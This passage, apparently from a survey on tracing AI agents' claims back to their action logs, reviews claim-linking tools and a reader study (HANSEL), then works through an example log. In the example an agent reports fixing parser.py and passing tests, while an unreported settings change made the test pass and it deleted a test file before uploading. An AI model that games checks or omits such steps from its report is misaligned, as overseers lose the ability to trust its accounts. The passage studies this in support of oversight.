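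- *Actions with Receipts* (2026) ties each claim to a quotation from the log, with its position and a hash of the text, so that anyone can detect a later change to either.
- *TRACER* (2026) has the agent name the supporting tool call for each sentence as it writes, instead of asking another program to find the link afterwards.
- *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes marking claims as unsupported or contradicted. A reviewer could then go straight to a claimed accuracy gain of 4.2 points that the experiment's log does not bear out.

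A valid link shows that the cited record exists and, for simple facts, that it matches the claim, but the record may still not be enough to support the claim. For example, the agent with the simulated client could have linked its assurance to a real passing test. Yang and colleagues, in the study of unfaithful reports, therefore suggest that a claim should also state which version it concerns, the conditions of the check and what remains unchecked. They have not tested whether such reports change what readers accept.

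The best evidence about readers comes from HANSEL, which uses a language model to select the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlight the relevant parts. The model found 86.3% of the pages that people had marked as evidence, and 80.2% of its selections were correct. Fourteen participants used both HANSEL and an ordinary display with source links, each of which included the full list of steps. On tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the ordinary display. Their accuracy on wrong answers was 67.9% with HANSEL and 60.7% without it, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Their confidence was also higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. As in other reader studies, better access to evidence made people faster and more confident but did not clearly make them better at catching mistakes.

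Links that start from claims also share the detector's blind spot. In the example, a program would link the first claim to the edits at events 7, 9 and 14 and the second to the test run at event 15. Both links would be valid, and event 11 would be attached to nothing. The display therefore has to work in the other direction too and show the steps that no claim mentions. Fourteen of the 18 events would qualify, which is most of the log again, so a program would have to restrict the list to lasting changes and protected events:

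| Agent's claim | Linked events | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| "I fixed date parsing in parser.py." | 7, 9, 14 | three edits to the file; the new test still failed after the first two |
| "The full test suite passes." | 15 | all tests passed after the last edit |
| none | 11 | a lasting change to settings.toml, after which the new test passed |
| none | 16, 18 | deletion of test_repro.py; upload to the shared copy |
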